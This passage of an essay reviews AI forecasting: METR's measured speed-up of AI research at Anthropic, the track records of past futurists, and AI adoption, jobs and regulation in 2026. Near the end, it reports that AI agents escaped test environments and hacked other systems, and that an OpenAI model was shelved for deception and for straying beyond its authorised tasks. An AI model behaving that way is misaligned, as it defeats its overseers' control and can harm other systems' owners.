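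The group's own corrections show how much a forecast depends on the structure of its model. With its middle settings, the *AI 2027* model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new one predicted December 2031. The developers attribute about two of the five years to a smaller effect from partly automated research, because the old model had assumed, without their noticing, that software never gets harder to improve. It also contained a bug. Another year came from counting the chips needed for experiments, one from expecting slower growth in chips and staff, and one from revised settings. A well-known forecast had therefore left out both Hanson's objection and the main bottleneck, and these repairs accounted for more of the revision than events during 2025 did.

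The model's simulations gave a 26 per cent chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43 per cent chance within three years. Lifland then used his own judgement to raise these to 30 and 60 per cent, partly because the model does not account for how AI could help design and make chips.

### Measuring the speed-up at Anthropic

In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected little new evidence about takeoff speeds during the following year. But METR published a good deal of it on 5 November 2026, after spending eleven weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted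 for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a threefold pace of AI progress as one in which every year brings as much progress as the period from before ChatGPT to GPT-5.

The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results. Its scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff also told METR the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but they need not contradict the lower figure. If AI made 45 per cent of the work 12 times faster and did not change the speed of the rest,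 the work as a whole would go 1.7 times as fast.

If feedback of the kind in the growth equation caused the whole speed-up, one can estimate the time left without knowing p, provided that it is above 1. Treat each point on the index as a fixed percentage gain in capability. If the growth rate has multiplied by x over a period of e years, the equation reaches infinity after a further

e/(x − 1) years

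If e is one year, METR's figure of 1.9 gives 1.1 years, which would be around the end of 2027. A figure of 1.3 gives 3.3 years, and a figure of 3 gives six months. METR's uncertainty about the present therefore leads to much greater uncertainty about the future.

The formula gives a false alarm if something other than feedback caused the rise. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI sped up at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, which suggests a new method rather than AI improving itself. A new method can raise k once without changing p. Epoch also warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check. Infobae reports a similar caution from METR, which added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, making the recent pace look faster by comparison.

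The choice of data also affects the estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysis, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of an intelligence explosion who complained that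 the report "is missing too much".

### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although many of the scenario's other measures had been running late. They used several methods to date the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher:

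| Method | Date | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Ignores further automation |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate; ignores further automation |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 | Ignores the speed-up from automation |
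| Extend the rising benefit to research from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 | Depends on how useful AI already was a year ago |
| A simple model by Davidson | During 2027 | Assumes that a software explosion happens |
| Keep only the simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 | Relies on a model that had not expected this speed-up |

The group's overall forecast of 2027 assumes that companies and governments do not deliberately slow down. Its members give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

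The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use the same few months of data from one company. If METR's lowest figure is right and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI's contribution is only 1 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 1.24. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so a figure of 1.24 would justify a much smaller revision.

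The February date comes from keeping only the simulations that matched the speed-up of 1.7 by November. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model had given that speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance. The mismatch may be due to chance, but the model may also be wrong, and selecting the simulations that matched November does not correct a faulty equation. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They looked for the fault but could not reach a strong conclusion.

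The AI Futures Project had been revising its forecast roughly every quarter. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update changed little. The surprise came within three months of the August update. If the filtered simulations are right, the next quarterly update will be due about when a superhuman AI researcher arrives.

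## How specific forecasts made decades ahead turned out

In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo forecast the next five years fairly accurately. A singularity and its effects could take much longer, so it matters whether forecasts can be as accurate over decades. Vinge's forecasts are the natural ones to check first because they were about the singularity itself.

### Vinge's routes and dates

In the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. In the text he gave a wider range, 2005 to 2030. No superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, Vinge's range will have been correct. But a 25-year range is much easier to get right than a single year, and Vinge gave no probability for it. Good, by comparison,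 had expected the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

Vinge based the window on the growth of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought machines would match the brain's raw computing power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, and that the machines of the day might be ten billion times too weak. Vinge accepted that if the minority were right, there might never be a singularity.

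Events have followed the first of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, computers. The second, computer networks, mattered in a way he did not describe. The Internet supplied much of the text that companies used to train their language models, but it has not itself become superhumanly intelligent. To advance the third route, combining humans with computers, Vinge recommended research on human-computer teams at chess tournaments and on ways to use a network without sitting at a desk. People soon did both, but neither made anyone superhumanly intelligent. Biology, the fourth route, has not produced a superhuman person either.

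Vinge's 1998 ranking did worse than the list. None of the four best bets in the message Hanson forwarded was AI as a deliberate project, the route companies took. His first choice was a very fast takeoff from finely distributed systems. He seems to have meant small processors scattered all over the world, and AI's rise over several years does not look like a very fast takeoff. A generous grader could still count this choice as a fit, since a neural network consists of billions of simple connected parts. His second choice, no singularity because software would become too complex to manage, looks weaker now that AI writes most of the code at Anthropic.

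### The signs he told readers to watch for

Vinge also named signs that a singularity was coming, and some that it was not.

| Sign | Position in late 2026 | Can one score it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting unemployment caused by technology | Young workers have lost ground in jobs exposed to AI, without widespread displacement | Yes, but only after several years |
| Ideas spread faster, and radical ones soon become commonplace | Nobody has an agreed measure | No |
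| Non-deterministic, "biological" methods of making software | Standard for the leading AI systems | Yes, and it has happened |
| Leading research groups no longer short of skilled people | AI does much of the coding, while people still choose the problems | Partly |
| Against a singularity: hardware levels off in the early 2000s | Single processors stopped getting faster so quickly, but total computing power kept growing | Depends on the measure |
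| Against a singularity: large software projects keep failing | Some still fail | No, because Vinge expected some failures either way |

The sign about software is the most impressive. In his 1998 replies, Vinge said he would bet against a singularity if programmers went on building large systems by deterministic engineering. If they turned to methods closer to biology, it was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in terms of animals. AI developers did turn to such methods. They make a language model by training a network of artificial neurons on huge amounts of text, rather than by writing out rules for its answers, and the finished model usually picks each word partly at random. The timing was good too. Dan Luu, a software engineer who worked at Google, recalls that in 2012 quite a few people there independently wanted the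 company to bet heavily on deep learning, which means training large networks of this kind.

Vinge's alternative was a law he made up, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Hardware 1,000 times as powerful would add three units of effectiveness, and hardware a million times as powerful only six. He admitted that he had not defined the unit. AI's capability has no natural unit either, so nobody can use the law to tell the two futures apart.

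Vinge's claim about how fast ideas spread has the same weakness. He thought the time an idea took to reach the wider culture had shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, though he added that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older. His own idea is a counterexample, because more than forty years passed between his *Omni* article and the declarations of 2026. But he also predicted that as the singularity approached, people would hear of it until "the notion becomes a commonplace", and that has come true.

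Vinge gave the sign about research staff a rough threshold, "crippling shortages", but did not say how anyone would recognise their absence. Unemployment is easier to measure. He specified that it must persist, so one bad year would not count, and that it must not result from jobs moving to new sectors.

### Kurzweil's own marks and other people's

Kurzweil made many more predictions that can be checked. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the years 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the 2009 section into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. He recruited nine volunteers himself, and a separate group took part through Youtopia, a website for volunteers. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 predictions and 34 volunteers, and Slashdot's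 *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results. Kurzweil (2010) had already assessed his own predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, where he counted 147 and found three of them wrong.

| Year predicted | Grader | Predictions | Right, at least weakly | Wrong, at least weakly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
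| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil called the remaining 12 per cent of his 2009 predictions partially correct.

Some of the gap comes from how he interpreted his own predictions. He counted phones in pockets and iPods pinned to blouses as fulfilling his prediction that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery. To judge his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, he counted cameras and music players as computers. He marked a prediction about displays that project images onto the eye as true because such displays existed and he had not said how many people would use them. Each interpretation is arguable, and counting a phone in a pocket seems more reasonable now than it did in 2010, but he settled nearly every doubt in his own favour. He also allowed himself a few extra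 years, arguing that he had made his predictions by decade, and called the late ones "essentially correct".

How many predictions a forecast contains is a matter of judgement. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Someone who counts this as two predictions marks one wrong and one right, while someone who counts it as one marks it wrong. Splitting a forecast can also increase the number of failures, as it did with Kokotajlo's chip factories.

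Kurzweil also stood to lose from a low score, because his businesses depended on the credibility of his vision, as IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out. One of them, Singularity University, charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training. Other futurists who grade themselves also give themselves high scores. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a futurist judged 66 per cent of his own forecasts correct and another 22 per cent essentially correct.

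Luu was far harsher than the volunteers. He graded a list of 59 Kurzweil predictions from Wikipedia, required each to be true as written, and passed 4 (7 per cent). He also objected to Armstrong's totals for 2019 because they add up individual votes even though volunteers could skip questions. When Luu's method is used to average the votes on each prediction and round to the nearest grade, only 3 of the 105 predictions are rated "true". This result should be read with caution because averaging pulls grades toward the middle. It also reduces the share rated "false", from 52 per cent of votes to 30 per cent of predictions (32 of 105). Both methods still give far more "false" results than "true" ones.

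All the volunteers who rated Kurzweil's predictions of realistic three-dimensional phone calls and of a fully convincing artificial sense of touch marked them false. One reader of Armstrong's results remarked in 2020 that Kurzweil had expected too much change in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Speech recognition and translation apps, for instance, had become good enough for ordinary use only in the previous few years. Some of his predictions may still come true, but later than he expected. Most of those for 2019 should be true by 2029 if he was ten years too optimistic, or by 2039 if events are moving at half the speed he expected.

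A prediction can also come true for a reason unrelated to the forecast. Kurzweil expected most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, to be remote by 2019. The technology existed by then, but most people preferred to meet in person. A year later, a pandemic made both predictions true in much of the world.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

A set of forecasts made about 33 years ahead did as well as Kurzweil's ten-year predictions, so the lower score of his twenty-year predictions may not mean that accuracy simply decays with time. The older forecasts come from *The Year 2000*, published in 1967 by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel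 of experts rate them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains that eight judges gave each forecast a mark from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"), and a forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower.

About 45 of the hundred forecasts passed under a fairly strict rule. A forecast failed if seven judges gave it a 2, meaning a good prediction that had come true, and the eighth gave it a 3, meaning "not yet", because its average was then 2.125.

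Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including transport, health, materials and defence. Computers and communication stood out, with about 80 per cent right, so the other fields together must have done worse than the overall figure. If 20 of the hundred forecasts were about computers and communication, 16 of those would have been right, leaving about 29 right among the other 80, or 36 per cent.

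The four highest-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many applications for lasers. Kahn and Wiener suggested that the cheap communication might use lasers and "light pipes", a combination that Bell Labs' patent lawyers had failed to imagine. Of the four lowest-rated forecasts, two were about human hibernation, one was about cheap ground-based missile defence, and one was about using nuclear explosives for purposes such as mining.

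Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. They also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations odds of up to five to one in favour, or a probability of about 83 per cent. They considered the innovations on the first list more likely than that, so they should have expected at least 83 successes, even if their statement about agreement meant something weaker, a possibility Muehlhauser considers. Untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question are typically right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, which is poor but much better than Kahn and Wiener's 45 per cent.

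In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) used the same book to argue that people exaggerate how fast the world is changing. Anyone who had projected forward the progress of the 1960s in materials, transport, drugs and ways of life would have expected far more change than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. Kay wrote that engineers could have built some of the missing products, such as automated grocery shops, but "we don't want them".

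### Three science-fiction writers

Kahn was a professional forecaster, and Kurzweil became famous partly for his forecasts. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well people did if they were not known for being right about the future. He commissioned a small firm, Arb Research, to collect predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and reported the results in 2022 in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". The results Karnofsky reports are for predictions at least 30 years ahead, though Arb had to guess the intended date of most of them.

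Karnofsky gives totals for all predictions and for those purely about what technology could do. Subtracting the second from the first gives the score for predictions about how technology would affect the economy or culture. He leaves out ambiguous cases and near misses, which the last column counts as failures.

| Writer | What technology could do | Effects on economy and culture | All, with unclear cases and near misses as failures |
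| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) | 35% (23 of 66) |
| Clarke | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) | 40% (129 of 325) |
| Heinlein | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) | 28% (19 of 67) |
| All three | 51% (110 of 216) | 35% (61 of 173) | 37% (171 of 458) |

Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected vehicles that hover a foot or two above the ground. Clarke foresaw in 1964 that people would be able to reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Heinlein got only one right of the 17 predictions that Arb rated as difficult and that could be clearly judged right or wrong.

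Karnofsky concludes that people often get 40 to 50 per cent of interesting long-range predictions right and look foolish mainly because they sound so certain. Luu thinks Karnofsky's scoring is too generous. He would count near misses as misses, and he found items marked "unambiguously right" that were hardly predictions. One said that something "may well" happen, which no outcome could contradict. Another was a series of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting. His complaint about the wording is fair, but nobody has rescored the whole set by his rules, so we don't know how much they would change the results.

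Scoring forecasts with a language model still involves judgement. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used OpenAI's models to extract and score predictions from one Asimov article. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions on different runs, and a more consistent one found 12 to 17. Spicer could match ten predictions with Arb's. Seven of them got the same score, and the model's scores for the others were generally harsher.

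Luu's own survey covers futurists from a list on Wikipedia, and the best of those he could score was right 10 per cent of the time. He compares them with the economist Bryan Caplan, who won 23 bets out of 23. Caplan mostly bets against people who make wild claims, so a reader would not learn from his bets what any new technology will do. Someone who makes bold predictions can be more useful despite a low score, but only if some of the bold ones come true. Luu found that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be dull, such as the widespread use of cochlear implants, which restore some hearing.

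### Why falling costs did not reveal the uses

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared what Americans had predicted over those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on their way to coming true. As with the later forecasts, predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than those about the technology itself.

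Kurzweil makes a similar distinction. He says that nobody can predict which company, project or technical standard will win, but that the price and capacity of information technology follow smooth curves through wars and recessions. A forecast by the futurist Patrick Dixon shows that such a curve may be of little help in predicting daily life. In 1998 he was roughly right about how far the cost of phone lines would fall, and concluded that by 2005 people would have a great many at home. According to Luu, Dixon also expected mobile phones and digital technology to spread, but did not foresee that they would leave people with little use for extra lines.

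Even forecasts of capacity did well mainly in computing. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler presented the speed of travel as another accelerating curve, from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 800 by 1958 and 18,000 in orbit. Airline passengers in 2026 fly at about the speed of the first jets. Toffler's curve looked as convincing as Kurzweil's, and guessing which would continue required some knowledge of engines and chips. Kurzweil extended the method too far when he predicted in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He assumed it was already rising by "almost a half a year" annually, but Luu puts the actual figure at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

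Forecasters can correct for their predecessors' mistakes and still be wrong. The physicist Gerard O'Neill observed around 1980 that earlier futurists had expected too much social change and too little spaceflight. He therefore predicted that by about 2010 there would be many colonies in space, with more under construction every year, but none had been built by then.

Luu thinks deep knowledge of a subject makes forecasts about it more accurate. His examples are Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who foresaw the browser's importance in detail, and the programmer Steve Yegge, who was right about half the time. But Luu chose them because he remembered them as accurate, and most of Yegge's predictions looked only five to ten years ahead. Wise, who did not select forecasters for their success, found that expertise in a particular field made no difference to accuracy and that general technical expertise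 made little difference.

Karnofsky had wanted the record in order to judge forecasts of AI. He argued that these deserved more trust than novelists' guesses, because researchers had spent thousands of hours on them and stated their uncertainty as probabilities. Luu replied that one of the main models behind them depended largely on an estimate of how far the cost of computing would fall, and that this estimate was close to a guess. Changing it moved the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, from 34 to 88 per cent. Luu also suspected Karnofsky of favouring evidence that AI would come soon. The model gave about even odds of transformative AI by 2055, a date more than twenty years too late if the forecasts of November 2026 are roughly right.

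## What adoption, law and public opinion in 2025 and 2026 show about social influence

Forecasters have mostly been better at predicting what machines will do than how people will respond, and Altman says the same of himself. In May 2026 he told a conference that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, as Thubron reported in *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*. In August, according to CTech, he told the podcaster David Senra that he had expected much more disruption "very quickly" after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, but found that "the economy just has so much inertia" because people keep doing the same things and buying from the same companies.

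Altman also gave a different explanation in that interview, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. He compared AI with smartphones before the iPhone, when most of the technology existed but nobody had the right idea for a product, and called this "mostly a product failure". If the products are at fault, one good design could spread within a few years, but a better product may not change much if habits are holding AI back. Altman had a reason to prefer either explanation to a lack of demand. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and CTech reports that it made an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the quarter to June.

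Society could affect either the pace of the change, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, or its character, as Pinch and Bijker argued about the bicycle, without affecting the other.

### More use, but not more profit

The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic has coincided with quick growth in the use of AI at work, but AI's effect on profits has not grown quickly. The table's figures for firms are Census Bureau data reported in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The figures for employees come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. The last row comes from an international survey by the consultancy McKinsey, described in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

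| Measure | A year earlier | Latest figure in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US firms using AI | 18% (around December 2025) | 25% |
| US employees using AI at work at least a few times a year | 45% | 53% |
| US employees using it at least a few times a week | 23% | 32% |
| US employees using it daily | 10% | 16% |
| Respondents reporting any effect on their organisation's profit | about the same | 37% |

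Daily use grew by 60 per cent in a year, while use of any kind grew by only 18 per cent. Half of American employees will use AI every day by early 2029 if daily use keeps growing by 60 per cent a year, or in 2032 if it keeps adding six percentage points a year. Either would be much quicker than the spread of electric motors through American factories. But an employee who asks a chatbot one question a day has changed much less than a factory that replaced its drive shafts with electric motors. In May, only 14 per cent of employees in organisations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

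Estimates of how far AI has spread also depend on what one counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 per cent of firms use AI, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of staff, because large firms use AI more. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 18 per cent with a survey of individuals, about 41 per cent of whom used generative AI for work in November 2025. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. In McKinsey's survey the figure is nearly nine in ten. A prediction made in 2023 that half of all companies would be using AI by 2026 could therefore be right or wrong, depending on the survey.

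The surveys agree more closely on AI's effects. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives had seen no effect on employment or productivity at their firms in three years. The executives who used AI averaged only about an hour and a half a week. In McKinsey's survey, four in five respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only about half as many reported any effect on profit.

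AI can save employees time without raising their firm's earnings. If it halves the time an employee needs for a task that takes up a tenth of a 40-hour week, it frees two hours, but the firm earns nothing from those hours unless somebody finds a profitable use for them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimates in its December outlook that AI adopted so far could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but says that firms will have to reorganise production to get the full gain (summarised in Nairametrics, *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge*, 2026).

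McKinsey's survey offers some support for this. About 6 per cent of respondents attributed at least 5 per cent of their organisation's profit to AI and said it had brought "significant" value. Nearly three-quarters of that group had fundamentally redesigned how work was done, compared with a quarter of the others. This resembles the history of factory electrification. But the group contains only 92 people, McKinsey has a commercial interest in the result because it sells advice on reorganising, and successful companies may find it easier to reorganise.

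Some of the delay comes from the technology rather than from organisations. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reports a European Central Bank survey in which AI users who saw no productivity gain most often blamed the time they spent checking and correcting the AI's output. A more reliable model would remove that obstacle without anyone changing a rule or a habit. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Slow adoption is therefore weaker evidence of social influence than it first appears, because unreliable or expensive AI would also spread slowly.

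### Jobs

In 2025, 32 per cent of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, only 14 per cent said it had. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern, so a change in respondents does not explain the gap.

American firms made the opposite mistake about their own use of AI. Lichtenberg reports that adoption reached 25 per cent, 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. About 28 per cent now expect to be using AI in another six months, probably including current users, as the expected totals do in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). So managers, who know their own firms better than outside forecasters do, adopted AI faster and cut fewer jobs because of it than they had expected.

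Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, used American payroll records to compare jobs that AI could affect more with jobs it could affect less. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. This left employment in the more exposed jobs 19 per cent lower relative to the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them.

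Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, and some of the trends began before many people used generative AI. Studies elsewhere are mixed. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that it is too early to determine the total effect.

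Employers' answers suggest that AI's effect on jobs is still small. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos que las empresas atribuyeron a la IA* (2026) reports an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers. Of firms that used AI, 11 per cent had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12 per cent of firms that did not use it, and 39 per cent of the firms using AI had added staff. Only 9 per cent of the AI-using firms that made cuts said AI had played a major part, or about 1 per cent of all firms using AI.

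Counts of layoffs that companies blame on AI are a poor guide, because they change far faster than the technology does. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) gives monthly figures from the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas: 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November.

### Four decisions that altered the technology or its use

Evidence about character has to come from cases where someone made a rule or a choice and one can reasonably estimate what would have happened without it.

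In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The law ordinarily reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the service would almost certainly not have started without the state's approval. Without that law, companies would probably have offered more drugs with less checking, though fear of lawsuits might have restrained them. The state thus controlled the form of the service quite closely. It also let AI prescribing begin earlier than the ordinary rules would have allowed, which shows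 that social influence can speed up a technology.

The effect of the European Union's rules is much harder to see. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Without these powers, the two companies would probably have released much the same models in 2026. Nobody can be confident of this, because companies that test more carefully to avoid an investigation seldom say so. The fines alone may not be much of a threat, and losing its European customers would matter more to OpenAI. At its June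 rate, the company's revenue is about $27 billion a year, so the largest possible fine would be about $800 million, or a fifteenth of that quarter's operating loss.

The Chinese company Moonshot provides the clearest comparison because it published a measure of how its own decision affected a model. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the increase that would otherwise have occurred, and the other five-sixths remained. Moonshot later published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so other people can try to train the missing skills back in.

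OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Without those standards, OpenAI would very probably have released it on schedule. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision changed which model people got but delayed a new one by only about a month.

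It is less clear that society was responsible for the last two decisions. Customers also dislike an assistant that deceives them, and OpenAI might have held the model back for that reason even if no government or campaigner had mentioned safety. If every choice a company makes counts as social influence, the claim that society shapes technology is true by definition and does not help a forecaster. The useful, narrower claim is that laws, customers and public opinion lead developers to make choices that engineering and competition alone would not.

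In IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that job losses also depend on such choices, because companies can build tools to replace workers or to help them. In line with this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where AI automates tasks, and was flat or rising where it assists workers. But some tasks may be easier to automate whatever companies decide. Young people's employment fell in work that relies on written, teachable knowledge, which language models learn easily from text.

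### Investors, neighbours and national attitudes

Habits and regulations mostly affect the use of AI, but investors can affect its development. In the June quarter, OpenAI's revenue covered about 35 per cent of its $19 billion in operating costs. Some of those costs may have been non-cash, but a company in this position depends heavily on other people's willingness to finance it.

That willingness weakened in the autumn. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.5 per cent, and an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Spending had not yet fallen with share prices. Lichtenberg reports that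 companies' AI investment worldwide will exceed $1 trillion in 2026. But construction plans and chip orders take months to change, so any effect on new models would appear later.

Local opposition to data centres works more directly. Data Center Watch, which tracks it in the United States, counted $64 billion worth of projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Of these, $18 billion worth were blocked and the rest were delayed. A company that fails in one county can often build in another, so the computing power lost is probably much less than these projects would have supplied. Opponents have more influence over where data centres are built, and perhaps over who pays for the electricity.

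Attitudes to AI differ greatly between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. But concern does not always stop people from using AI. In the European Central Bank's surveys, more respondents expected AI to increase their risk of losing a job than to raise their household's income, yet 44 per cent of employed respondents used it at least weekly.

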